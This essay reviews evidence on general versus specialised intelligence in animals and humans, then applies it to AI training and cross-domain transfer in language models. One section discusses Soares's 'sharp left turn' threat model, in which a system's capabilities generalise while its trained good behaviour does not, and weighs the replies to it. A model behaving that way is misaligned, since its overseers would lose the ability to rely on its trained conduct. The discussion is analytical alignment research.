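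In one experiment, a *Portia* spider on top of a tower could see two boxes, one containing lures made from dead spiders and the other containing pieces of leaf. A separate walkway led to each box, and water, which *Portia* avoids, surrounded the apparatus. To reach the lures, the spider had to climb down, walk away from them, and find the start of the correct walkway. Once it left the top of the tower, the experimenters removed the lures and leaves so that it could no longer guide itself by looking at them. In total, 251 spiders chose the correct walkway and 15 chose the other, whereas random choice would have split them about evenly.

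The spiders had no training and only one trial each. Cross and colleagues conclude that the ability is innate, and that people are wrong to assume innate behaviour must be inflexible. The spider seems to form a plan and keep some representation of the prey's location after the prey has gone.

*Portia* shows that an animal doesn't need a large brain to plan. It is much weaker evidence for a general ability, because *Portia* often takes indirect routes when it hunts. The experiment gave the spiders a familiar kind of problem in a new apparatus, so their ability to plan may be limited to hunting. A better test of generality would be whether *Portia* can learn to use a detour for something unrelated to hunting, and whether the spiders that learn this fastest also learn other things quickly.

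### When generality pays

Both accounts make sense for some ways of life. A specialised solution is quicker and more reliable when every generation faces the same important problem. A general ability is more useful when food, weather or companions are unpredictable, because what worked for an animal's ancestors may not work for it. Birds that innovate more are better at colonising new areas. This fits the idea, though it doesn't show whether new places select for inventiveness or inventive birds are more likely to survive there.

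Burkart and colleagues think that unpredictability isn't enough, because an animal that learns everything by trial and error will waste time and may get itself killed. They emphasise social learning, which makes a general ability safer to rely on and lets each generation practise skills that would be hard to discover alone. Young orangutans, for example, are very wary of objects they have not seen their mothers or other familiar orangutans handle, so they spend their effort on things an experienced adult has already found useful. People depend on social learning more than any other animal does. Octopuses are a difficult case for the theory, since they are flexible problem solvers but grow up without parents to copy.

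Lefebvre reports that brain size, after allowing for body size, explains only 13.4% of the variation between bird families in how many kinds of technical innovation they produce. He suggests that a large brain may be necessary for this sort of flexibility but not sufficient.

### Better tests

Nobody knows how reliable many of the tests are. A test's reliability is the correlation between animals' scores on it and their scores when they repeat it. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* warns that a low correlation between two tasks may mean that they share no mental process, or only that they are unreliable measures. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.56 will show up as only 0.28. Repeating each test on the same animals would show how much of the apparent specialisation is noise.

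Researchers would also need to check that they are comparing abilities. The psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that non-human vertebrates don't differ in intelligence, and that one species may do worse on a task because of its senses or motivation. Few researchers now accept the proposal as it stands, but his warning about tasks still holds. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* recommends comparing specific, measurable capacities instead of overall intelligence. That would make comparisons between species fairer, but researchers would need to measure many capacities in the same animals to find out whether those capacities have a common cause.

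The best evidence would come from changing one ability and seeing whether others change too. Food-storing birds offer a natural version of this experiment, because researchers can compare them with close relatives that don't store food. If selection has improved only the storers' memory for places, the modular account is right about those birds. If the storers are also better at unrelated tasks, storing food has probably favoured something more general.

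Training is a more direct method. Burkart and colleagues describe an experiment with 29 mice in which training in working memory raised the animals' general scores, largely by improving their ability to ignore distractions. The benefit was smaller when the training demanded less of that ability. This suggests that at least part of *g* in mice is a mechanism they use in many tasks. It could still be one widely useful skill among several, which could be tested by training each of the others separately and measuring how far the improvement spreads.

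## Why humans learn so widely, and what carries over to machines

Some other animals seem to have a general ability of some kind, but no other species learns calculus, contract law or how to fly a helicopter. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, thought it couldn't explain why humans can. According to Pinker, Wallace reasoned that a hunter-gatherer needed a brain only slightly better than a gorilla's, and that natural selection never produces more ability than a species needs. He concluded that a superior intelligence had guided human development.

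Researchers now have four main ways to explain why humans learn so widely without assuming that anything guided the process. Humans may have gained this ability because they have more neurons, because reasoning, cooperation and language reinforced one another, because new links formed between abilities that had been separate, or because culture accumulated. People who argue about AI often assume one of these explanations without saying which.

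### A larger primate brain

In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain made larger. Her team broke brain tissue down into a suspension of cell nuclei and counted the nuclei. The average human brain has 86 billion neurons, about as many as she would expect in a primate brain of that size.

Being a primate helps humans a great deal, because primates pack neurons more tightly than rodents do. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is more than 30 times as heavy, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only 10 or 11 times as heavy. A rodent with a human-sized brain would have only about 12 billion neurons. At 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, the human brain needs about 516 kilocalories a day, a quarter of what the body uses. Herculano-Houzel suggests that our ancestors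 could get this much energy only once they cooked their food.

She also predicted, wrongly, that people have more neurons than any other animal. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant. But 251 billion of those were in the cerebellum, perhaps because of the elephant's special needs in sensing and movement. The rest of the brain had only about 6 billion.

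The explanation fits the evidence better if we count only neurons in the cerebral cortex, as other researchers had already proposed. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives 12 to 16 billion for people and 6 to 11 billion for large-brained species such as whales and elephants. But the human figure is uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and the lowest would put people in the same range as whales.

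A more serious problem is that people had brains about the size of ours long before anyone did algebra. Herculano-Houzel estimates from the size of fossil skulls that Neanderthals had roughly as many neurons as we do. A large brain may be necessary for learning algebra, but something else must explain why people eventually learned it.

### Reasoning, cooperation and language

Pinker builds on Tooby and DeVore's idea of the human cognitive niche. He argues that reasoning, cooperation and language evolved together because each made the other two more valuable. A person who teaches someone to fish keeps the skill, unlike a person who gives away a fish. Language lets people teach with very little effort, so they gain more from cooperating. Cooperation in turn makes language worth having, since there is little point in sharing useful information with enemies.

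One of his examples is how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. The hunters light a smoky fire at one entrance to a burrow, watch for smoke to find the other entrances, and block them. Once, they dug several holes without finding the animal. One man then pushed a knotted vine down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened at the ground for the knot. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo at once.

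Pinker thinks our ancestors were well placed to start this process because they had grasping hands, walked upright, ate meat and lived in groups. He acknowledges that we may never know exactly why it happened to them, because there is only one such species to study. It is also unclear whether group living was a cause. Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues (2025) point out in *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* that companions can make life either more or less uncertain, and that less uncertainty reduces the need for cognition.

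This doesn't yet answer Wallace, because hunting doesn't require calculus. Pinker first replies that abstract reasoning doesn't come naturally to people. In most times and places, people have had exact numbers only for one and two, and people who haven't been taught physics have ideas about motion that resemble medieval theories.

His second reply is that people reuse old ways of thinking on new subjects. We say that a messenger went from Paris to Istanbul, that an inheritance went to Fred, and that a light went from green to red. The logic carries over with the words. A messenger who has gone to Istanbul is no longer in Paris, and a light that has gone to red is no longer green. Young children make this connection themselves. One asked, "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?", using a word for space to talk about time.

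### Links between separate abilities

In *The Prehistory of the Mind* (1996), the archaeologist Steven Mithen proposed that earlier humans had separate intelligences for tools, animals and social life, and that modern humans gained "cognitive fluidity", the ability to combine them. Carving an ice-age figurine from Germany with a human body and a lion's head, for example, seems to require knowledge of both animals and people. Mithen also thought Neanderthals rarely made bone tools because they didn't connect animals with toolmaking. But in 2013 Marie Soressi and colleagues reported specialised bone tools that Neanderthals in France had made for working hides, which weakens this part of his case.

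The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke suggested that language provides the links. Her evidence came from experiments in which a person or animal sees something hidden in a corner of a rectangular room, is disoriented, and then has to find it. Suppose the correct corner has a long wall on its left and a short wall on its right. The diagonally opposite corner looks the same, so someone who uses only the room's shape will choose correctly half the time. If one wall is blue, combining its colour with the room's shape identifies the correct corner.

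In 1986 Ken Cheng found that rats looking for food in a rectangular box often confused diagonally opposite corners, even when the walls looked different. Linda Hermer and Spelke reported in 1994 that toddlers aged 18 to 24 months did the same. An adult hid a toy in a corner of a room about four feet by six, then covered the child's eyes and turned the child around. The children searched the correct corner and the one diagonally opposite about equally, whether or not one wall was blue, while adults used the blue wall to tell the corners apart.

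Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson then tested the role of language directly in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition* (1999). Adults who repeated a recorded passage aloud during the task searched both corners, like the toddlers. Adults who clapped back a rhythm during the task still used the blue wall. Spelke's group concluded that people join the two kinds of information with a phrase such as "left of the blue wall", which they can't form while repeating other words.

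Later experiments undermined this conclusion. Amy Learmonth, Nora Newcombe and colleagues found that toddlers did use a coloured wall in a larger room, eight feet by twelve. The toddlers had no more language in this room, but the wall may have been a better guide, because the direction of a distant landmark changes less as a child moves about. Other researchers found that rhesus monkeys and a species of small fish, which have no language, could combine a room's shape with a landmark, although some of these animals had much more practice than the toddlers.

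In 2008 Kristin Ratliff and Newcombe tested adults again. Repeating speech did not stop people from using the coloured wall if they had clear instructions or a larger room, and in the small room a spatial task without words interfered at least as much as repeating speech did. These results show that people don't need language to make a useful combination, though it may still help them notice or remember one.

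In *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought*, Hummel and Heaton (2025) propose a different mechanism. A cat only needs to attach one property to one object to tell that it can walk on a surface. Representing that one object will fit inside another requires keeping track of both objects and the role of each. Hummel and Heaton think symbolic thought needs this ability and a second one, lining up one set of relations with another, as a student does when matching the parts of a physics problem to an equation. Their 17 simulations supported the idea that both are necessary. Such simulations show what certain designs can do, but they can't establish which change occurred in our ancestors.

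### Culture

In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that all such theories give individual cleverness too much credit. In the 1840s Sir John Franklin took two ships into the Arctic on the best-equipped British polar expedition up to that time. The ships became trapped in ice at King William Island. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for centuries, and the island was rich in animals, but Franklin's men all died of hunger and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead poisoning. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dog sleds, and his crew survived.

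Franklin had far more men to feed than Amundsen, so the comparison is imperfect. Boyd and colleagues describe a second case without that problem. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older and more knowledgeable Polar Inuit of Greenland. For about 40 years the survivors had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears. They remembered that these tools existed but could not work out how to make them, and their numbers fell. When other Inuit arrived in about 1862 and showed them how to make all three, they adopted them immediately.

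If people depend this much on each other's knowledge, they should be unusually good at learning from others from an early age. Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), the study behind the chimpanzee and toddler scores that later researchers searched for a general factor. The physical tasks covered space, quantities and cause and effect. The social tasks covered learning by watching, communicating, and working out what someone else wanted or could see. The average share of correct answers was roughly as follows:

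| Domain | 105 children aged about two and a half | 106 chimpanzees | 32 orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social | 74% | 36% | 33% |

The children matched the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and did twice as well on the social ones. If people were simply cleverer at everything, the children should have been ahead on both. Frans de Waal and colleagues objected that all the testers were human, so only the apes had to read the signals of another species. This probably exaggerated the social gap, though it can't explain why the children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks. Older children would do better, but by then they have also had years of teaching.

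Cecilia Heyes goes further in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), arguing that culture also gives people some of their ways of thinking, including imitation and the ability to understand other minds. Her model case is reading, which skilled readers do automatically even though it is too recent to have evolved genetically. *The origins of human cumulative culture* allows a larger role for biology. It suggests that dependence on culture came first and favoured people who were better at passing it on, so advanced thinking was largely a result of culture.

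Chimpanzees raised in human homes have never learned to talk, so culture can't be the whole explanation. A learner also needs the right sort of brain to benefit from teaching. But Franklin's men had the same sort of brain as the Netsilik, so the two groups' abilities must have differed because of what they had learned. Most plausibly, biology made people able to learn widely and culture supplied most of what they learned. The experiments are much less clear about whether the biological part was extra neurons, a new kind of link, or mainly a talent for learning from others.

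### Evolution beside training

To use the human story as a guide to AI, we have to decide which part of it training resembles. George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020), in *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, compared each trained network to an animal suited to its own niche, like a frog that excels at catching flies. They credited the flexible intelligence of mammals to a new structure, the neocortex, and expected general AI to need a new design too. The comparison suited the game-playing networks of the time much better than it suits today's language models. Crows solve problems very well without a neocortex, so that particular structure can't be essential for flexible behaviour.

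In meta-learning, an inner loop learns a particular task, and an outer loop adjusts the learner so that it does well across many tasks. *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior* (Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2020) compares evolution to the outer loop. Natural selection may favour instinct in an environment that never changes, and learning in one that changes between generations but is fairly steady within each. By analogy, developers who want a good learner should train it on tasks that keep changing but remain stable long enough for learning to help. This is a reasonable suggestion for an experiment, but the analogy is not evidence that it will work.

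Training an ordinary language model fits the two loops poorly:

| | Human evolution and life | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| What selection or training changes | Genes, according to how many offspring survive | The weights themselves, according to errors and scores |
| What the next generation inherits | Genes, and whatever other people teach it | The design and data, and sometimes the weights |
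| What an individual learns in its lifetime | Nearly all its knowledge and skills | Whatever its context and notes can hold |
| Where culture enters | After birth, over many years | At the start, as training text |

The human genome has about three billion letters, each carrying two bits. Even if every letter concerned the brain, that would be about six billion bits for 86 billion neurons, or 0.07 bits per neuron. Genes can therefore specify how to grow a brain that learns, but they can't hold much of what it will know. Pretraining puts knowledge directly into a model's weights, much as childhood experience puts it into the brain. But pretraining also has to turn a random network into one that can learn from context, an ability people get partly from evolution.

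### Soares's sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares uses the human case to predict a sudden change in AI. He expects some system to eventually begin generalising well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering without training for its most impressive feats, as people did with rocketry. He calls this change a "sharp left turn" because he also expects any good behaviour the system learned in training to generalise less well than its abilities.

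A chimpanzee has an estimated 28 billion neurons, and a human has only about three times as many. That difference seems to separate an animal that uses simple tools from one that builds rockets. If an ordinary increase in scale took our ancestors past a threshold, a larger AI model might pass one just as unexpectedly.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered an earlier version of the argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that natural selection hardly selected chimpanzees' ancestors for skill at technology or at passing on culture, so easy improvements remained unmade. When those abilities began to matter for survival, progress was fast. AI developers try to make useful systems from the start, so they should find the easy improvements early and see steadier progress.

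Christiano's reply depends on developers measuring the abilities that matter. They have many tests for coding and mathematics, so they should notice improvements in those quickly, but they have far fewer tests of whether a system can learn an unfamiliar job over six months. They could go years without making an important improvement in that ability, much as apes did with toolmaking.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope objected more generally to drawing conclusions about AI from evolution. An animal learns an enormous amount in its life, but most of it is lost when the animal dies because the genome can't store it. Pope argues that human abilities grew rapidly once culture let each generation keep what the last had learned. AI training has no comparable loss to eliminate, since it saves its results directly in the weights, which developers can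 copy.

This seems right about training but not entirely right about use, because a released model still loses what it learns in each conversation, much as what an animal without culture has learned is lost when it dies. If developers found a reliable way to keep and share those lessons, the system could improve very fast. That improvement would come from a specific and visible change in how the system learns, rather than from crossing an unexpected size threshold.

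The human record therefore doesn't give us reason to expect AI to become general suddenly, though it doesn't rule that out either. People became able to do far more over tens of thousands of years, with little sign of a change in brain size, and Pope's explanation fits that at least as well as Soares's does. Soares's weaker claim that a learner can eventually do things very unlike anything it was selected for still holds.

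### Why observers always find intelligence

A more hopeful argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so AI can't be terribly hard for engineers to build. But as Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life, everyone able to think about the question would live on a planet where it had evolved. We therefore can't directly infer from our own existence whether the evolution of intelligence was likely or extremely lucky.

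How much this matters depends on an unsettled question about probability. In Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. On one view, you should reason as if you were a random member of whichever group exists. You were certain to be in one of those ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 10 in 1000 chance if it landed tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails.

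The other view adds that your existence already favours the outcome with more people. That makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, and learning the number cancels this out, leaving even odds. When applied to evolution, this view overwhelmingly favours worlds where intelligence evolves easily, because they contain far more people like us. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. On the first view, we have to look at the details of what happened on Earth.

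Some abilities evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, yet octopuses, crows and elephants all separately evolved good memories and some use of tools. Our being here to observe these animals did not require them to evolve such abilities. In a set of slides, Shulman lists three ways to read the evidence. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, the step up from a crow or chimpanzee may be very hard, or the common ancestor may by luck have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend.

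Timing provides another clue. Call a step hard if it would normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. The chance of completing *n* hard steps in order by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*<sup>*n*</sup>. Among planets where all the steps happen before the planet becomes uninhabitable at time *T*, the share that finish by time *t* is therefore

(*t* / *T*)<sup>*n*</sup>

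Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to evolve on Earth, which may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. If evolving intelligence required seven hard steps, meaning very unlikely ones, it would have appeared as early as it did here on roughly one in five of the planets where it evolved. With a hundred hard steps, that share would fall to about three in ten billion. Evolution may therefore have needed a few hard steps, but probably not a long series of them. On planets where intelligence evolves, these steps also tend to be spread out over time, so Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

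One such step could still be what made people able to learn so widely, so the evidence doesn't show that this ability is easy to produce, though it does make the problem look less difficult than it might have been. The human brain is also proof that something able to learn this widely is physically possible and can run on about 516 kilocalories a day.

Developers can't count on repeating what evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems in one year would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations a second, while the best supercomputer of the time ran at 10<sup>16</sup>. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's inefficiency, but nobody knows how much computation that would save.

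Language models skip most of that work by learning from what people have written down. This gives them much of the Netsilik's knowledge, at least in its printed form. But Chollet's warning about chess programs applies here too, so the models' broad knowledge is poor evidence that they could learn as widely as people do.

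## Does training in one domain help in another?

Pretraining puts grammar, chemistry and contract law into the same set of weights. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that different tasks share hidden structure, practice at one task should often improve others, including some with little training data. Goldfeder and colleagues expect domains to compete, so adding one should make the model somewhat worse at the others, and separately trained specialists should outperform it.

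Patel's main complaint doesn't depend on who is right, because a model could benefit from transfer throughout its training and still learn nothing after release. But the AI companies' plan to train models in thousands of practice environments does depend on transfer.

### What a training step does to another task

A model's loss on a task is a number that measures how badly it is doing. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry for each weight, showing how quickly the loss would rise if that weight increased. Training moves the weights the opposite way, so if tasks A and B use the same weights θ, a step on B will also change the loss on A. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, use a standard approximation for the size of this change:

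*L*<sub>A</sub>(θ − η*g*<sub>B</sub>) ≈ *L*<sub>A</sub>(θ) − η⟨*g*<sub>A</sub>, *g*<sub>B</sub>⟩

Here *g*<sub>A</sub> and *g*<sub>B</sub> are the two gradients and η is the step size. The angle brackets mean the inner product, which you get by multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with gradients *g*<sub>A</sub> = (1, 0.5) and *g*<sub>B</sub> = (0.5, 1). The inner product is 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, so a step of size 0.01 on B lowers the loss on A by about 0.01. Training on B helps A because lowering either weight reduces both losses. If *g*<sub>B</sub> is (−1, 0.2) instead, the inner product is −1 + 0.1 = −0.9, and the same step raises the loss on A by about 0.009. The tasks now need opposite changes to the first weight, and the small benefit to A from lowering the second doesn't make up for it.

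Real models have billions of weights. Two unrelated vectors with that many entries almost always have an inner product close to zero relative to the product of their magnitudes, so a training step on one task will usually have very little effect on an unrelated task.

The formula has two weaknesses. It is symmetrical, so it predicts that a small step on A should help B exactly as much as an equal step on B helps A, but transfer in real training is often unequal. It is also uninformative about a task the model has already learned well. The gradient is almost zero near the lowest point of the loss, so the formula predicts that no small change can do much harm.

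Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, found a case where training on later domains lowered a model's score on an earlier one. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on coding, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, one after another. Its mathematics score rose from 59.6 to 66.5 during the mathematics stage, then fell to 57.7 by the end. Yet when they trained the model on all four domains at once, the inner product of the gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed close to zero. This total for the whole network hid conflict between the two domains in some parts and agreement in others.

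Ding and colleagues therefore add a second term for curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move. This term is half the curvature times the square of the distance moved. Moving a distance of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss if the curvature is 100, but only 0.005 if it is 1. At the end of the mathematics stage, curvature in the direction they suspected of causing the damage was four to seven times as high as in comparable random directions. So later training can harm an earlier skill without opposing it overall, if it moves a few sensitive weights.

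### Training on mathematics alone

Developers rely heavily on mathematics in reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 publicly available models that were good at mathematics and found that, for most of them, the improvement in mathematics had not carried over to other domains.

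They then ran a controlled comparison by training copies of one 14-billion-weight model on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions. Another was trained with reinforcement learning, where its only feedback was whether the final answer was right. Each figure below is an average over four tests, in per cent.

| Tests | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
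|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, coding and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but the four scores behind that average come to 51.0.)

The middle row overstates the benefit of imitation because it includes the planning test. On that test, the original model scored 10.7, the model trained by imitation 68.6 and the model trained by reinforcement learning 65.4. Neither trained model had practised planning, so the original was probably failing for some simple reason, such as presenting its answers badly. Without that test, the averages are 36.6 before training, 37.5 after imitation and 46.2 after reinforcement learning, so imitation gave almost no benefit outside mathematics. Imitation also lowered the coding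 score from 29.7 to 21.9, while reinforcement learning raised it to 40.6.

Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's word probabilities much less than imitation did. This makes sense, because reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already gives some of the time, while imitation teaches it to write like another model. The result also fits the curvature term, since a smaller change should do less accidental damage. So mathematics practice can help in other domains, but whether it does depends greatly on the training method.

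### Six domains at once

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tested how training in each of six domains affected performance in the others. They built Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems with checkable answers in mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles, tables and simulation (predicting what a piece of code will do). For each domain, they trained a copy of a model on 3,000 problems, and they trained another copy on all 18,000 combined. The results were similar for models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

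The model got noticeably better at mathematics, coding and science when it trained in other domains. It improved little at logic, simulation and tables without training in those domains. Even in mathematics and coding, most of the improvement was on the easier tests.

The copy trained on all six domains did about as well on each domain as the copy trained only on that domain, and sometimes better. It was trained on the same number of problems from that domain, plus 15,000 from the others. This is evidence against the competition Goldfeder and colleagues expect, at least for these six domains, which all involve reasoning.

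Specialist models still scored higher on some tests. The 7-billion-weight model trained on the full Guru collection beat its best rival by an average of 7.9 points over 17 tests, but it scored 77 on a standard mathematics test, while a rival trained mainly on mathematics scored 87. The same rival scored 58 on a coding test, where the Guru model scored 83, and under 1 on logic puzzles, where the Guru model scored 39. The rivals had different training data, so this comparison is looser than the one between copies.

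Specialising further can also reduce transfer. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a varied set of mathematics problems with mostly hard ones, a competition mathematics score rose from 15.8 to 21.7, but a basic coding score dropped from 82.3 to 73.1.

Cheng and colleagues think mathematics, coding and science benefit so easily from training in other domains because pretraining covers them so well. Practice in almost any domain may draw out knowledge the model already has, just as a pupil who learns to read each question twice gets better marks in history and chemistry without learning more of either. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) supports this explanation. It reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat, scored by a second model, improved mathematics and coding nearly as much as practising mathematics did. Practising mathematics improved open-ended conversation much less, because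 that improvement depended on using a model as the judge and practising open-ended requests.

One way to tell whether training taught a model new skills or drew out knowledge it already had is to give the original model many attempts at each problem. If it eventually solves as many problems as the trained model, training has mainly made it more reliable. On competition mathematics, the original 7-billion-weight model matched the Guru version at 64 attempts. On logic puzzles, the Guru version could solve problems that the original still couldn't. But the model needed practice in logic itself, so the clearest sign of new skill comes from a domain that gained little from training in other domains.

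### Mixing domains and choosing between them

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) describes a later experiment that better handles the problem of badly presented answers. It started with a 4-billion-weight model already fine-tuned on 14 million examples, then trained separate copies by reinforcement learning in five domains. Each column below gives percentage scores on one test.

| Reinforcement learning on | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Following instructions | Using tools |
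|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.0 | 55.9 | 42.7 | 79.5 | 50.1 |
| Mathematics | 77.7 | 59.6 | 58.5 | 80.6 | 50.3 |
| Coding | 61.6 | 65.0 | 46.6 | 78.7 | 50.6 |
| Science | 64.7 | 57.7 | 53.8 | 78.9 | 49.6 |
| Following instructions | 67.8 | 60.8 | 49.6 | 90.9 | 50.6 |
| Using tools | 57.6 | 63.0 | 46.1 | 81.3 | 59.1 |
| All five together | 81.2 | 63.2 | 53.6 | 93.5 | 60.7 |

Training in mathematics, coding or science improved scores in the other two, and practising mathematics improved the science score more than practising science did. Almost no scores fell. But training in any one of the other four domains didn't improve tool use by even one point. According to the paper, this is because practice in those domains never involved calling a tool or taking several turns. Adding the other domains to tool-use practice raised the tool-use score slightly, from 59.1 to 60.7.

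The tool-use column matters most for the companies' plan because tool use is the most like a new job. Practice at four other kinds of work did not prepare the model for it. This doesn't refute the plan, which would cover thousands of domains, including some that involve tools, but it suggests that transfer depends on the practice having something specific in common with the job.

Yang and colleagues tested whether gradients can predict which domains will help. They trained small models on the same six kinds of problem as Guru, with 1,000 of each. Practising table problems raised the simulation score by 14.6 points, compared with 5.0 for mathematics. They then wrote a program that repeatedly measured how well each domain's gradient agreed with the others' and trained the model more on the domains that agreed best. The program also took into account which domains the model was currently learning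 from.

Over 14 tests, one model averaged 33.9 with this method, 31.8 when the program picked domains at random, and 32.1 when it picked them based only on current learning. A second model scored 31.3, 29.2 and 28.5, respectively. The improvement is small but consistent, so gradients seem to contain useful information about transfer.

Comparing gradients doesn't capture all of the help that training in one domain gives another. The gradients for mathematics and coding agreed least with those for the other domains, and often opposed them, so the program gave both domains less training than random choice would have. Most of the mathematics and coding scores were still higher than under random choice. Yang and colleagues suggest that training in other domains had strengthened some general problem-solving ability, which comparing gradients at each step would miss. That would support the single-learner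 view, but these models had at most 3 billion weights, and nobody has yet shown what the general ability consists of.

### Many teachers, one student

Some developers now train specialist models and then combine them. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes taking copies of a pretrained model and turning each into an expert in one domain, such as mathematics, coding or following instructions, through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The company then trains a single student model to imitate more than ten of these experts. This replaced an earlier stage of reinforcement learning on a mixture of domains.

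The method is called on-policy distillation. The student writes its own answer to a problem, and at each token the relevant expert supplies the probabilities it would have given to every possible next token. Training then reduces

*L*(θ) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub> *D*<sub>KL</sub>(π<sub>θ</sub> ‖ π<sub>*i*</sub>)

where π<sub>θ</sub> stands for the student's probabilities, π<sub>*i*</sub> for those of expert *i*, and *w*<sub>*i*</sub> for the importance of that expert. *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose the student is evenly split between 54 and 56 as the answer to 7 × 8, while the mathematics expert gives 56 a probability of 90%. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51. If the student raises its own probability for 56 to 80%, the divergence falls to about 0.04. The student gets this kind of guidance at every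 token, whereas in reinforcement learning it often gets only one score for the whole answer.

*On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, from the electronics company Xiaomi, among the models built this way.

Developers may train domains separately before combining them because it is convenient, so the practice doesn't show that the domains interfere much. DeepSeek says that distillation avoids the loss of performance common in mixed training, but *To Mix or To Merge* found little such loss. Its distilled student averaged 61.6 over nine tests, and its mixed model averaged 61.2 with only 58.3% of the computing time. The paper suggests that developers may prefer distillation because they can adjust the importance of each expert and the training schedule as they go.

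Distillation shows that one set of weights can hold the skills of ten or more experts, which is evidence against the view that current networks are too small to be generalists. But it doesn't show that the skills help one another, because the experts learned separately. Coding practice could not improve the mathematics expert, and the student model might simply store each expert's skills separately.

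Wang and colleagues tested whether a model could combine skills as well as store them. In some of their experiments, a student model with 8 billion weights learned two skills from separate teacher models and was then tested on tasks that needed both. It had come within about 5% of its teachers on the separate skills, but it scored 18% to 24% below the better teacher on the joint tests. For example, after training in coding and in reading long documents, it scored 44 on questions about long pieces of code, the same as before the training, while its teachers scored 50 and 58.

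The gap is less serious than it sounds. The teachers in these tests were stronger models from outside the student's own training, so the student might have fallen short because it was too small. Compared with its own earlier scores, the student improved at repairing software and at mathematics in financial documents, got slightly worse at another long mathematics test, and scored about the same on long code. Mixed reinforcement learning left a similar gap of 26%, so distillation probably isn't the main cause of the gap.

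They also compared the changes to the weights. The changes that each teacher produced in a student of its own, scaled and added together, explained between 11% and 19% of the change in a student with several teachers. The equivalent figure for mixed reinforcement learning was under 0.25%. A distilled student therefore looks a little more like a sum of specialists than a model trained on the mixture does, though such a sum leaves most of the change unexplained in both cases.

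### Experts inside one network

Many large models contain small networks called experts, a name that can suggest specialists in subjects such as chemistry or law. In this design, called a mixture of experts, some layers consist of many of these networks side by side. For each token, a router scores the experts, sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and combines their outputs. The larger version of DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion weights but uses 49 billion of them, about 3%, on any one token. It also has shared experts, which process every token.

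Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a broad model might succeed by sending different problems to different parts of itself. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router sends individual tokens, rather than whole problems, to different experts, and nothing in the design assigns an expert to a subject. In DeepSeek-V4's first few layers, a fixed formula picks the experts from the token's identity alone, so the token "python" goes to the same experts whether the text is about snakes or software. DeepSeek also discourages the router from sending too much of any one text to a few experts, which makes it harder for a single expert to handle all the chemistry in a chemistry paper. Experts may still come to specialise in subjects during training, but the name "expert" doesn't show that this has happened.

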